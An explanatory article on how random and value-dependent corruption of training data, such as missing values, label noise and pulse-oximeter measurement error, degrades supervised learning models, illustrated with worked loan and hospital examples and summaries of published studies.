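# How Learning Systems Degrade When Training Data Is Corrupted: Random and Value-Dependent Errors

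## Random and value-dependent corruption: the basic distinctions

Supervised learning is the branch of machine learning in which a computer fits a model to examples with known answers, then uses the model to predict the answers for new cases. Each example has features, which are the quantities or categories the model uses to make its prediction, and a label, which is the answer. For instance, a bank can fit a model to its past loans and use it to estimate which new applicants will repay. Six invented applicants illustrate the format.

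| Applicant | Age | Income (thousands a year) | Housing | Outcome (the label) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24 | 22 | rents | defaulted |
| B | 31 | 28 | rents | defaulted |
| C | 45 | 34 | owns | repaid |
| D | 29 | 40 | rents | repaid |
| E | 52 | 58 | owns | repaid |
| F | 38 | 118 | owns | repaid |

Corruption is any difference between the true data and the data recorded for training. A model learns only from the recorded data, so if a clerk mistakenly types 220 for Applicant A, the model learns from a rich person who defaulted. Corruption is common, and *A Comprehensive Introduction to Label Noise* (Frénay and Kabán, 2014) cites estimates that put encoding errors in real databases at around five percent.

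Researchers rarely have a dataset whose errors are already known, so they usually measure the damage by adding errors to clean data. The easiest way is to change entries chosen at random. Real errors often depend on the values themselves, as when people with high incomes skip the income question or annotators mislabel borderline cases. The terms "random" and "not random" are too coarse for discussing whether randomly added errors fairly represent real ones.

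### Noise, confusion and gaps

Additive noise is an error added to the true value of a number. If applicant C earns 34 but the form has 36, the error is +2. Category confusion replaces the correct category with another, as when B rents but the record has "owns". It can affect labels as well as features. A missing value is an empty cell, which might occur because F declined to state an income.

Some errors don't fit the "truth plus noise" description well. *CURED* (Chandler, Jäger and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a web tool for injecting and repairing errors in tables, gives the example of a wrong unit that multiplies a number by ten. Applicant A's income of 22 becomes 220, an error of 198, while Applicant F's income of 118 becomes 1,180, an error of 1,062. The size of the error depends on the income even if the affected applicants are random.

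A corruption rate also depends on whether it is a share of cells or of rows. One wrong income in the table above corrupts one of 24 cells (4%) but one of six rows (17%).

### Rubin's three mechanisms for missing values

Statisticians developed terms for missing data before terms for corrupted data. According to *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (2018), they commonly assumed before 1976 that values went missing completely at random. In *Inference and Missing Data*, Rubin (1976) asked when an analyst can safely ignore the process that caused the missing values. The answer depends on which of three mechanisms produced them.

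Let X be the complete table, including the values nobody recorded. The missingness indicator M is a table of the same shape, with a 1 where a value is missing and a 0 elsewhere. (Some authors swap the 0 and the 1, which doesn't change the formulas.) X consists of the recorded values, X_obs, and the missing values, X_mis. The mechanisms differ in what the probability of M depends on.

Values are missing completely at random (MCAR) if it depends on nothing in the table:

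P(M | X) = P(M)

Suppose a faulty scanner loses one income in ten, regardless of the applicant. The incomes are then missing completely at random (MCAR), and those that survive are a fair sample of the whole. *Marformer* (Singh, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that MCAR does not require every column to lose values at the same rate. The scanner may lose incomes more often than ages, or always lose the two together, as long as the losses do not depend on the values.

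Values are missing at random (MAR) if the probability depends only on recorded values:

P(M | X) = P(M | X_obs)

Suppose people apply through a web form on which income is optional, and 40% of renters leave it blank, against 5% of owners. Among renters, someone earning 22 is as likely to leave it blank as someone earning 40. Such gaps are called "missing at random" (MAR), a misleading name because they are random only once we know who rents, not in the everyday sense. Singh and colleagues point out that if a loan officer decides whether to ask for a payslip by reading the rest of the form, the resulting gaps are always MAR, because the officer has not yet seen the income. The gaps may not be MAR if the officer also reacts to something that never enters the record, such as the applicant's car.

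Everything else is missing not at random (MNAR). The probability of a gap still depends on unrecorded values after one has taken the recorded ones into account:

P(M | X_obs, X_mis) ≠ P(M | X_obs)

In the standard example of data missing not at random (MNAR), high earners withhold their income because it is high. MNAR also covers values missing for unrecorded reasons. The textbook section *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* describes a scale that wears out and misses more readings over time, while the heavier objects happen to be weighed later. If nobody notes the wear, the recorded weights are too light on average.

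The short formula for MAR is slightly imprecise, because which values belong to X_obs depends on M. *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* (Seaman, Galati and colleagues, 2013) gives the strict version. For any pattern of gaps m, and any two complete tables x and x* that agree on every cell m leaves visible, MAR requires that P(M = m | X = x) = P(M = m | X = x*). The paper also found that Rubin's original condition concerned only the pattern of gaps that actually occurred, while most later authors apply it to every pattern that could have occurred, often citing Rubin for it. Rubin's 1976 paper did not mention MCAR, but it had a companion condition, "observed at random", which together with MAR is roughly equivalent to MCAR.

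What the taxonomy buys is permission to ignore. For methods based on likelihood, meaning the probability a model gives to the recorded data, Rubin showed that an analyst can leave the cause of the gaps out of the calculation if the values are MAR and the parameters of the gap-making process are separate from those of the data. Under MNAR there is no such permission, and a small calculation shows why. Suppose Applicant F's age and housing suggest a 20% chance of an income above 100. Suppose too that people above 100 leave the field blank half the time, and everyone else 5% of the time. After seeing the blank, the chance that F earns above 100 is

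(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.71

So the blank is strong evidence about the income. But the calculation needs the 50% and 5% figures, which we can't get from the recorded incomes alone because the people whose incomes would reveal the 50% left them blank. The same empty cell could have come from any of the three mechanisms. The later discussion of detection methods covers how far we can use data to distinguish these mechanisms.

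### The same distinction for noise and confusion

Nothing in this logic is special to gaps. Chandler and colleagues treat a missing value as just one type of error and sort all errors by the same three-way question, under the names errors completely at random, errors at random and errors not at random. On the loan table the scheme comes out like this:

| The error depends on | Missing income | Noise in income | Confusion of "rents" and "owns" |
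|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in the data | A scanner loses one income in ten | Typing slips add or subtract a little, alike for everyone | A clerk ticks the wrong box for one applicant in ten |
| Another column | Renters leave the field blank more often | Renters guess their income, owners copy it from a payslip | Younger applicants misread the question more often |
| The true value of the same cell | High earners leave the field blank | High earners understate their income | Some renters tick "owns", but no owner ticks "rents" |

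These categories nearly match Rubin's, but he distinguishes dependence on recorded values from dependence on unrecorded ones, whereas the distinction here is between dependence on another column and dependence on the same column. Dependence on something the bank never asked about is MNAR for Rubin but has no obvious row here. In practice, gaps are also easier to locate than wrong numbers. A gap is visible, so M can be read directly from the data, while a wrong number looks like any other number. *MechDetect* (Jung, Chandler and colleagues, 2025) notes that for errors other than gaps, one has to obtain the error mask (its name for M) another way, such as by outlier detection.

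For altered values, dependence can also enter in two places, the selection of entries and the change made to them. Sáez (2022) separates these two procedures in *Noise Models in Classification*, a review of 72 ways to add artificial errors to data. In the wrong-unit error, for example, chance selects the entries, but the change is proportional to the income. Random corruption in the strict sense is independent of every value in the data, both in which entries it affects and in how large it is. All other corruption is structured. Value-dependent corruption is structured corruption that depends on the true value of the entry it alters or removes, as in the table's bottom row.

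Label noise has a parallel taxonomy, but its names are misleading. Frénay and Kabán distinguish label noise completely at random, which depends on neither the true class nor the features; label noise at random, which depends only on the true class; and label noise not at random, which also depends on the features. Because the true class is the correct value of the corrupted entry, label noise "at random" is value-dependent, and its closest counterpart among Rubin's mechanisms is MNAR, not MAR. Calling the three types uniform, class-dependent and feature-dependent label noise avoids this confusion.

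A transition matrix describes uniform and class-dependent noise completely. Each row is a true class, each column a recorded class, and each entry the probability that the one ends up as the other, so every row sums to 1. Suppose a branch refinances 40% of its bad loans and marks the old ones as repaid, while it never marks a good loan as bad:

| True outcome | Recorded as defaulted | Recorded as repaid |
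|---|---|---|
| Defaulted | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Repaid | 0 | 1 |

Under uniform noise with rate ρ and c classes, every diagonal entry is 1 − ρ and every other entry is ρ/(c − 1). Sáez warns that some authors use "uniform" or "symmetric" for a different method, which draws the new label from all c classes, including the correct one, with probability ρ/c each. With three classes and ρ = 0.3, the usual method makes 30% of labels wrong and the variant only 20%, so the same reported noise level may mean different amounts of noise in two papers. Feature-dependent noise needs a separate matrix for every kind of applicant, which is much of why it is hard to handle.

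### Lost information and changed relationships

Corruption can reduce the information in the data, which more data repairs. It can also change the relationship between input and label, in which case more data only increases the model's confidence in the wrong relationship. Both effects appear in an example where the bank has a thousand loans and incomes are sorted into low and high. The proportions come from an example by Singh and colleagues; the lending story and the error rates are added for illustration.

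| | Defaulted | Repaid |
|---|---|---|
| Low income | 400 | 100 |
| High income | 100 | 400 |

Among low earners, 80% default. If the scanner loses half the incomes at random, about 200 defaults and 50 repayments remain among the recorded low earners, so the default rate is still 80%. The estimate is less precise, with a typical error of 2.5 percentage points instead of 1.8, but twice as many loans would restore the original precision. *An Interdisciplinary and Cross-Task Review on Missing Data Imputation* (Fan, 2026) makes the same point generally: values missing completely at random (MCAR) reduce statistical power but add no bias.

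Suppose instead that the bank fills in missing incomes from later correspondence, and that it has lost touch with most defaulters. It then has incomes for 90% of the borrowers who repaid and 10% of those who defaulted. Of the low earners with a recorded income, 40 defaulted and 90 repaid. Their default rate appears to be 31%, and data on a million loans would only give a more precise estimate of that same figure.

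These gaps are MAR because they depend only on the outcome, which the bank always records. Even so, dropping the incomplete rows can bias the results. Under MAR, the bank can correct this bias by calculating the share of each group with a recorded income and weighting each complete row by the inverse of that share. The weighted counts are 40/0.1 = 400 and 90/0.9 = 100, which restores the original 80%.

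Value-dependent gaps can do less damage than this. If nine in ten high earners withhold their income, regardless of whether they later repay, 10 defaults and 40 repayments remain among the high earners whose income is recorded, so their repayment rate is still 80%. The bank has lost much of its information about high earners, but the relationship between income and repayment is unchanged.

Random corruption can do worse. Suppose 20% of the income categories are flipped at random, low to high and high to low. The recorded low earners now include 340 defaulters and 160 repayers, so the default rate among them drops to 68%. Real low earners default as often as before, but the records mix some high earners in with them, and collecting more data the same way won't separate the two groups. Whether corruption is random is therefore a different question from whether it changes the relationship in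 the data, and much loose argument about "realistic" errors comes from confusing the two.

Value-dependent corruption is more clearly worse than random corruption when it affects labels. Randomly flipping 20% of the outcomes lowers the recorded default rate among low earners from 80% to 68%, so "defaulted" remains the best guess for them. The branch that records 40% of its defaults as "repaid" also corrupts 20% of its labels, or 200 in 1,000. But this leaves only 240 of the 500 low earners, or 48%, recorded as having defaulted, so the best guess from the record changes to "repaid".

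Label errors and input errors also differ in how well they can be undone. Iacovissi, Lu and Williamson (2023), in *Corruptions of Supervised Learning Problems*, studied whether adjusting the loss function, the penalty that training minimises, can cancel out corruption. The theory supplies such adjustments for label errors, but the paper proves that, in its setting, the classical adjustment is not enough for input errors. Roughly, a label error changes only the answer that training checks a prediction against, while an input error changes the information the model uses to make the prediction.

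### Filling the gaps

Many learning methods cannot accept missing values, so the analyst must either delete the affected rows or fill in the values with estimates, which is called imputation. Mean imputation uses the average of the recorded values in the column, and median imputation uses the middle one. For categories, the usual choice is the most common value. Model-based imputation predicts the missing value from the other columns. A popular version, missForest, starts with rough guesses, fits a random forest (a large set of decision trees whose predictions are combined) to each column in turn, updates the guesses, and repeats until they stabilize.

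Suppose Applicant A's income is missing. The other five incomes have a mean of 55.6, pulled up by F's 118, and a median of 40. A very simple model, which uses the mean income of the other renters, gives 34. This is the closest of the three to the true value of 22, so using the housing column helps. If F's income is missing instead, the mean is 36.4, the median is 34, and the mean among the other owners is 46, all far below the true value of 118. If F left the field blank because the income was high, nothing in the recorded incomes would lead any of these methods to 118.

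Fan lists further drawbacks of mean and median imputation. Every filled cell in a column gets the same number, which shrinks the column's spread and weakens its relationship to the other columns. Model-based imputation preserves more of these relationships but also makes the data look more regular than they are. Multiple imputation addresses this by filling each gap several times with different plausible values and combining the results.

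Imputation can also do harm when the missing values themselves had done little. In the earlier example of a thousand loans, nine in ten high earners withhold their income. Most recorded incomes are therefore low, so filling the blanks with the most common category puts 450 high earners, 360 of whom repaid, among the low earners. The default rate in the low-income category falls from 80% to 52%. A model that treats "blank" as a separate category avoids this error and correctly learns that 80% of applicants who leave the field blank repay. This works only as long as new applicants leave the field blank for the same reason.

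### Clean and corrupted test data

Researchers score a model on test data, which are examples held back from training. In one common design, they corrupt the training data and leave the test data clean, which measures how far the model's predictions have moved from the truth. In another, they corrupt both, which is closer to the situation of a bank whose only way of collecting data is flawed. The two designs can rank the same models in opposite order.

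For the branch that hides 40% of its defaults, we can compare two rules. The first predicts default for low earners and repayment for high earners. The second, which a model would learn from the branch's own labels, predicts repayment for everybody.

| Rule | Correct on clean test labels | Correct on labels with the same errors |
|---|---|---|
| Predict by income | 80% | 68% |
| Predict "repaid" for everybody | 50% | 70% |

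The useless rule scores best on the corrupted test, so a bank relying on that test would pick the wrong model. Frénay and Kabán warn more generally that noisy labels make performance estimates unreliable.

When inputs are corrupted, a model often does better on test data with the same corruption than on clean data. A model trained on the randomly flipped income categories learns a default rate of 68% for "low income". If new applications contain flips at the same rate, 68% is the correct figure for the people in that category, and the model is doing as well as the data permit. On clean applications the correct figure is 80%, so the model is off by 12 points. Singh and colleagues point out that when values are missing, training and test data may have different missingness mechanisms even if the people and their true values are the same, as when a bank makes the income field compulsory.

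### The scores

Four scores recur in the experiments on corrupted data.

- Accuracy is the share of predictions that are correct.
- F1 combines precision (the share of predicted defaults that are real) with recall (the share of real defaults that the model finds) in a harmonic mean, and runs from 0 to 1.
- R-squared, for numeric predictions, is 1 minus the model's squared error divided by the squared error of always guessing the average; 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than the average, and negative values are worse.
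- AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk than a randomly chosen repayer, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Accuracy, F1 and AUC can lead to very different judgments of the same model. A model that gives all six applicants in the first table the same low risk and predicts "repaid" for each has an accuracy of 67%, an F1 of 0 for defaults, and an AUC of 0.5.

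## Measurement error in a numeric input: the pulse oximeter

A pulse oximeter is a small clip, usually worn on a finger, that estimates oxygen saturation, the percentage of the blood's haemoglobin that is carrying oxygen. It shines light through the skin and calculates the percentage from how much the blood absorbs. Doctors use the reading to adjust a patient's oxygen supply. Hospitals also store it, so it can become an input to models that predict how patients will fare. The reading's error depends on the patient's skin tone and on the true saturation. Random error is simpler, and its effect on a linear model has an exact formula.

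### Random noise flattens the slope

Suppose a hospital wants to predict a severity score y from the saturation x, and the true relationship is a straight line with slope β. The record contains w = x + u, where u is additive noise with mean zero, independent of x and of everything else that affects y. Least squares, the usual way to fit a line, sets the slope to the covariance of input and outcome divided by the variance of the input:

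fitted slope = cov(w, y) / var(w)

The noise has no covariance with y, so the numerator is still cov(x, y), which equals β × var(x). The denominator is larger than before, because the variances of independent quantities add up. Hence

fitted slope = β × var(x) / (var(x) + var(u))

| Variance of the noise, relative to the input's | Standard deviation of the noise, relative to the input's | Factor on the slope |
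|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 0.990 |
| 3.2% | 18% | 0.969 |
| 100% | 100% | 0.5 |

An error one tenth as large as the normal spread between patients reduces the slope by only 1%. An experimenter can therefore make random noise look harmless or ruinous by choosing its size. This matters when interpreting the noise settings of the 50-table benchmark discussed later.

Suppose the true saturations have a mean of 95 and a variance of 4. The severity score is 20 at the mean and rises by 2 for each point saturation falls, so the true slope is −2. If the noise also has a variance of 4, the fitted slope is −1. A patient with a true saturation of 91 has a score of 28, but the fitted model predicts 24 even when 91 is measured perfectly.

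With noisy readings, 24 is the right answer. If the true values and the noise both follow bell curves, the patients who read 91 have an average true saturation of 93, because a reading that low is usually partly bad luck. Their average score is 24. The mean squared errors of the two lines, leaving aside everything else that affects severity, are:

| Slope | Clean test readings | Test readings with the same noise |
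|---|---|---|
| −2 (the true slope) | 0 | 16 |
| −1 (fitted to noisy data) | 4 | 8 |

The flattened line predicts better than the line with the correct slope when readings are noisy, but worse when they are clean. Even so, its error is smaller on clean readings than on noisy ones, so a good score on clean data does not show that the slope is right. Adding more patients does not correct the slope. An analyst who knows the variance of the noise can correct it by dividing the fitted slope by the factor by which the noise shrank it, or by using the extrapolation method described later.

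When a model has several inputs, part of the weight that a noisy input loses shifts to the inputs correlated with it. Suppose two inputs have equal variance and a correlation of 0.8, and only the first affects the outcome. If the first is measured with noise whose variance equals the input's own, its weight falls to 26% of the true value, and the second input gets a weight equal to 59% of that value. Someone judging importance by the weights would wrongly conclude that the second input matters more.

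All of this depends on the noise being independent of x. Suppose the device compresses the scale, so that every reading is 20% closer to 95 than the true saturation is. A true 90 reads 91, and a true 85 reads 87. The fitted slope is then −2.5, steeper than the true slope, but predictions from these readings are perfect because each reading still corresponds to exactly one true value. Although this error depends entirely on the true value, it harms predictions only when the model is given readings from a more accurate device.

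### Noise as a penalty on large weights

The flattening has another interpretation, which explains why people add noise to training data on purpose. Measure x and y from their means, so that the line needs no intercept, and average the squared error of a slope b over the noise. The terms containing u alone vanish because u has mean zero, and what remains is

average of (y − b(x + u))² = average of (y − bx)² + b² × var(u)

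Fitting noisy inputs is therefore equivalent to fitting clean inputs with a penalty of var(u) times the squared slope. Ridge regression adds this same penalty deliberately. *Marginalizing Corrupted Features* (van der Maaten, Chen and colleagues, 2014) shows that, for linear models with squared error, the equivalence holds for every corruption that is right on average and whose variance does not depend on the data. Corruption whose variance does depend on the data produces other penalties. Poisson noise, for example, has a variance equal to the value it disturbs, so it penalises the weights of inputs with large typical values more heavily.

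Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, extended the argument to neural networks. The noise has mean zero and variance η², and is uncorrelated between inputs. Bishop expanded the network's output y(x + u) as a Taylor series and averaged over the noise. This left the ordinary squared error plus a term with first and second derivatives of the output. The part with second derivatives vanishes, to order η², at the point where training ends up, so the penalty is

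(η² / 2) × average of the summed squares of ∂y/∂x

The penalty is large wherever a small change in an input causes a large change in the output. For a linear model, the derivative is the weight, so the penalty is again the ridge penalty. The derivation assumes that the noise is small and the dataset is large.

A penalty can help because weights fitted to few examples partly reflect chance. Suppose the true slope is 1 and the estimate from a small sample has a variance of 0.25. Multiplying the estimate by 0.8 introduces a bias of 0.2 but cuts the variance to 0.16, so the expected squared error falls from 0.25 to 0.20. Halving the estimate instead raises the error to 0.31. Van der Maaten and colleagues found gains of this kind in practice when they trained with Poisson noise, whose size depends on the value. Test accuracy improved on almost all of their datasets of counts, such as word counts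 in documents.

However, these results concern noise that the analyst controls. Bishop assumes a new random error each time the network sees an example, and van der Maaten and colleagues in effect train on infinitely many noisy copies of each example. A hospital has only one noisy reading per measurement, and a large network can memorise that reading as easily as the true value.

A better match between training and test data can also be mistaken for a benefit of the penalty. In *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues, 2025), a team at the German Aerospace Center trained an image network on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. They turned 20% of the pixels black or white in some of the training images. A network trained only on clean images classified about 25% of equally damaged test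 images correctly. With damage in 10% to 20% of the training images, the figure was about 91%. The paper describes the noise as a regularizer, that is, a penalty of Bishop's kind, but the match between training and test images explains the gain better. A penalty that prevents overfitting should also improve accuracy on clean test images, and that accuracy stayed near 92% with the lightest damage and slipped to about 91% with the heaviest.

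### Images that are mostly noise

Bishop's analysis covers small noise. Tahmassebpur, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs*, a study from June 2026, went to the other extreme. It used three standard collections of small grey images: handwritten digits (MNIST), items of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and cursive Japanese characters (KMNIST). The labels stayed correct, and the images were corrupt in one of two ways, both governed by a level p between 0 and 1:

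- Replacement noise swaps each pixel, with probability p, for a random brightness.
- Additive noise records every pixel as (1 − p) × truth + p × random value, so the image fades as the noise grows.

In the main experiment, the networks had three hidden layers of 128 units, trained on 54,210 images with replacement noise, and were tested on clean images. People can barely recognise the training images when 75% of the pixels are replaced. Networks trained on those images still classified 80% to 90% of the digits and 70% to 80% of the clothes and characters correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

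The explanation turned out to be simple. For infinitely wide networks near p = 1, Tahmassebpur and colleagues derived what the network computes, and to a first approximation it is a comparison with class averages. If m_i is the average of all clean training images in class i, and m the average over all classes, the network picks the class for which

Σ x_k × (m_ik − m_k), summed over the pixels k,

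is largest. This is a centroid classifier, one of the oldest methods there is. The same rule comes out whatever the depth of the network, its activation function (the nonlinear step in each unit) or the exact distribution of the noise.

Replacement noise shrinks the differences between class averages but keeps their order. The average of a pixel over a class becomes (1 − p) × its clean average + p × the average of the noise, and the noise term is the same for every class. At p = 0.9, a difference in brightness of 0.3 between two class averages shrinks to 0.03. That difference is still detectable because averaging over the 5,421 images in a class reduces the standard deviation of a pixel's random part from about 0.29 to about 0.004.

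The theory also predicts that the signal-to-noise ratio grows in proportion to (1 − p)² × pixels × images per class, where p is the noise level. Going from 90% to 95% noise cuts the ratio to a quarter, and using four times as many images offsets this. In tests on digits at 97% noise, the measured exponent for pixels × images was 1.03, compared with the predicted 1. Networks of finite width followed the centroid rule from about 90% noise upward and learned a finer rule below that.

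The paper warns that this result does not make networks robust to bad inputs in general. The rule works because the class averages of digits, clothes and characters look different. If half the pictures in every class were photographic negatives, all the averages would be the same grey and the rule would be useless. The rule also relies on noise that is independent of the image. A camera that lost bright pixels more often than dark ones would shift the class averages by different amounts, and averaging over more images would not remove the shift.

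In another experiment, Tahmassebpur and colleagues also added noise to the test digits. For each level of test noise, training with about the same level of noise worked best, as with the slopes of −1 and −2 above. Each network still scored highest on clean test images, as in the linear example. Training at about 65% noise gave the best results on average when the test noise level was unknown.

### What paired blood samples show about the oximeter

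Pulse oximeters are a rare case where the error in a real input can be observed, because a laboratory can measure oxygen saturation directly in arterial blood. Records of adults receiving oxygen at the University of Michigan Hospital from January to July 2020 contain 10,789 pairs of readings from 1,333 White and 276 Black patients. Each pair consists of an oximeter value and an arterial value taken within ten minutes of each other. Records from intensive care units at 178 hospitals in 2014 and 2015 add 37,308 pairs from 7,342 White and 1,050 Black patients.

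The dangerous error is a reading that looks acceptable when the patient's oxygen is low. The table gives the share of oximeter readings between 92% and 96% taken when arterial oxygen saturation was below 88%.

| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 2020 | 88 of 749 (11.7%) | 99 of 2,778 (3.6%) |
| 178 hospitals, 2014–2015 | 160 of 939 (17.0%) | 546 of 8,795 (6.2%) |

In both sets, the oximeter missed low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. Adjusting for age, sex and circulatory status barely changed the Michigan figures (11.4% for Black patients and 3.6% for white patients). *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients* (Valbuena, Seelye and colleagues, 2022) extended the comparison from intensive care to general wards of the Veterans Health Administration, using data from 2013 to 2019.

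These percentages measure the device's error only indirectly. Recorded race is a proxy for skin tone, which nobody measured, and doctors order arterial samples for only some patients. The share of missed cases also depends on how common low oxygen is, so two groups with identical errors would show different percentages if low oxygen were more common in one. The AUC does not depend on how common low oxygen is, but it also differed in Michigan, where the oximeter reading detected arterial saturation below 88% with an AUC of 0.84 for Black patients and 0.89 for White patients.

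Random noise alone would produce some missed cases, for the same reason that patients with a reading of 91 in the earlier example averaged 93. But noise that is the same for everyone would not lower the AUC for one group unless the groups also differed in their true saturations. The oximeter's overestimate in patients with dark skin tends to grow as true saturation falls, so the error depends on both skin tone and true saturation, which makes it structured and partly value-dependent in the background section's terms.

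A model that receives only the oximeter reading must assign the same average risk to all patients with the same reading. In the Michigan data, 187 of the 3,527 readings between 92% and 96% (5.3%) came from patients whose oxygen was actually low. A model that learned this figure would be correct for the hospital as a whole, but it would understate the risk for Black patients by more than half and overstate it for White patients. The error is also associated with outcomes that hospitals try to predict. Patients whose low oxygen the oximeter missed had similar organ-function scores to other patients when the sample was taken, but later had worse scores and died in hospital more often.

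### A threshold that moves for one group

A hypothetical example shows how such an error affects a model. The oximeter is exact for patients in group A. For patients in group B, it is exact at 96%, but below that it shows only half the shortfall, so a true saturation of 88% reads as 92%.

| True saturation | Reading in group A | Reading in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 96 | 96 | 96 |
| 92 | 92 | 94 |
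| 90 | 90 | 93 |
| 88 | 88 | 92 |
| 84 | 84 | 90 |
| 80 | 80 | 88 |

A ward that gives oxygen whenever the reading falls below 90 treats patients in group A when their true saturation is below 90, but patients in group B only when it is below 84. The same rule therefore has an effective threshold six points lower for group B.

Training a model on correct labels does not necessarily fix this. Suppose 80% of the patients belong to group A, true saturations in both groups are spread evenly between 80 and 96, and the label records whether the true value is below 90. The model receives the reading but not the group. Every patient with a reading below 90 has low oxygen. Between 90 and 93, only the patients from group B do. Because the oximeter compresses group B's values into half the range, group B makes up a third of the patients at these readings, though only a fifth of the total. The model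 correctly learns that these patients have a 33% risk of low oxygen, and since that is below one half, it predicts "not low" for all of them.

The model therefore misses 60% of the low-oxygen cases in group B and none in group A. Its overall accuracy of 92.5% does not show this difference. If the record included the group, the model would learn a cut-off of 93 for group B and make no mistakes, because within each group a reading corresponds to exactly one true value. The harm from this error depends on whether another column accounts for it. Knowing the group would not recover values lost to random noise.

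The outcome is worse if the hospital also takes its labels from the oximeter, defining low oxygen as a reading below 90. The model then scores 100% on the hospital's own test data while missing the same patients in group B. The hospital can detect these misses only by checking against the blood samples.

### Unequal noise rates that nobody knows

Random errors can be more harmful than value-dependent ones, unlike in the oximeter example. Learning theory has a result of this kind for a setting where the inputs are yes/no features that flip at random and the labels are always correct. The framework is PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning. An unknown rule from a known family labels the examples, and the learner must find, with high probability, a rule that is wrong on at most a share ε of cases, however the cases are distributed.

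Goldman and Sloane's *Can PAC Learning Algorithms Tolerate Random Attribute Noise?* (1992; journal version 1995) found that tolerance depends on whether all features have the same flip rate. If they do, an algorithm can learn monomials, which are rules like "yes if features 1, 4 and 7 are all yes", at any flip rate below one half, even without knowing the rate. If each feature flips independently at its own unknown rate, no algorithm can tolerate more than a very small amount of noise. *List Learning with Attribute Noise* (Cheraghchi, Grigorescu and colleagues, 2020) gives the limit as 2ε. Once the rates exceed 2ε, no algorithm can guarantee an error of at most ε, regardless of how much data or computing time it has.

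Under malicious noise, an adversary may replace a share of the examples with anything, and the limit on that share is ε/(1 + ε) for a target error of ε. For a target error of 1%, the limit is 0.99% of examples under malicious noise and a flip rate of 2% per feature under random noise. One rate counts whole examples and the other counts features, but both limits shrink in proportion to ε. In this sense, Goldman and Sloane call random noise with unequal rates "nearly as harmful as malicious noise".

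The proof uses two situations that produce identical data. In a hypothetical case, the true results of two medical tests, A and B, differ in 10% of patients.

- In one hospital, the disease is present exactly when test A is truly positive. The laboratory records B faultlessly and flips 10% of the A results at random.
- In another hospital, the disease follows test B. The laboratory records A faultlessly and flips 10% of the B results.

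In both hospitals, the record shows two tests that each disagree with the diagnosis in 10% of patients, independently. A learner therefore can't distinguish the hospitals from their records, even with a billion patients. But for the 10% of patients whose true results differ, the correct diagnosis in one hospital is wrong in the other. Any rule's error rates in the two hospitals therefore add up to at least 10%, so the rule is wrong for at least 5% of patients in one of them. With a flip rate of 10%, no learner can guarantee an error rate below 5%, which explains the factor of two.

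The limit applies when the learner does not know the flip rates, the guarantee has to hold for even the hardest distribution of cases, and accuracy is measured on true test results. Cheraghchi and colleagues stress this last condition. If the hospitals only want predictions from future records with the same flips, the ambiguity is harmless, since any rule does equally well in both situations. The image networks avoided the problem because every pixel had the same noise level and 80% accuracy is a much looser target than a small ε.

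One response to the ambiguity is to output a short list of rules that includes an accurate one. Here the list would be "follow A" and "follow B". Cheraghchi and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that does this for short monomials when the true features are sufficiently independent. For majority votes over half the features, the list must grow exponentially with the number of features.

Some rules cannot feasibly be learned from noisy features, even when the learner knows the exact noise distribution. A parity rule depends on whether the number of "yes" answers among certain features is odd, so flipping any one of those answers reverses the result. With 20 relevant features and a 10% flip rate, the parity of the recorded features matches the true parity only 50.6% of the time, barely better than chance. Bshouty, Jackson and Tamon (2001), in *Uniform-Distribution Attribute Noise Learnability*,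 proved that no algorithm can learn the class of parity rules from a feasible number of examples unless the noise strongly favours particular patterns of flips.

Bshouty and colleagues cite a result by Decatur and Gennaro that simpler rules, such as monomials, can be learned efficiently once the learner knows how often each feature flips. In the example with two tests, a small audit of the laboratory's recording would show which hospital the data came from. Paired blood samples similarly reveal the oximeter's errors, provided that they cover every skin tone and the full range of saturations.

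## Wrong labels in image datasets

The networks trained on noisy pixels had damaged pictures with correct labels, but photograph collections more often have intact pictures with wrong labels. Experiments on wrong labels mostly use MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes), and ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes). In the experiments described here, the training labels are wrong and the test labels are correct.

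In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), Rolnick, Veit and colleagues tested how many wrong labels a network can tolerate when the number of correct ones stays the same. For every correctly labelled training image, they added a fixed number of images with labels drawn at random from all the classes. With 100 random labels per correct one, a convolutional network (the standard type for images) still recognised 91% of the handwritten digits in MNIST. With ten, a larger network classified over 85% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. With five, the right class was among a network's top five predictions for 70% of ImageNet images. Simple models did worse, and a perceptron, which has no hidden layers, recognised only about 40% of the digits with 100 random labels per correct one.

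In a dataset of fixed size, every wrong label replaces a correct one, which makes learning harder than if the wrong labels were added to the correct ones. Rolnick and colleagues found that losing correct labels does more damage than adding wrong ones.

### Why random errors leave the ranking intact

*Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (Oyen, Kucer and colleagues, 2022) derives how much label noise an ideal classifier can withstand. An ideal classifier is given the exact probability of each recorded label for each image and picks the most probable one.

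Suppose an image belongs to class k with true probability p_k, there are c classes, and uniform label noise makes a share ρ of the labels wrong. The record shows class k either because k is correct and the label survived, or because another class is correct and its label changed to k:

recorded probability of k = (1 − ρ) × p_k + ρ/(c − 1) × (1 − p_k)

Collecting the terms with p_k gives

recorded probability of k = p_k × (1 − cρ/(c − 1)) + ρ/(c − 1)

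Every class has its probability multiplied by the same factor and increased by the same amount. As long as the factor is positive, the most probable class stays the most probable. The factor reaches zero at ρ = (c − 1)/c, which is 90% for ten classes and 99.9% for ImageNet's 1,000. A blurry photograph that is probably a cat shows the effect with ten classes:

| Share of labels wrong | Cat | Dog | Frog | Each of the other seven |
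|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| 60% | 30% | 13% | 10% | 7% |
| 81% | 16% | 11% | 10% | 9% |
| 90% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 95% | 7% | 9% | 10% | 11% |

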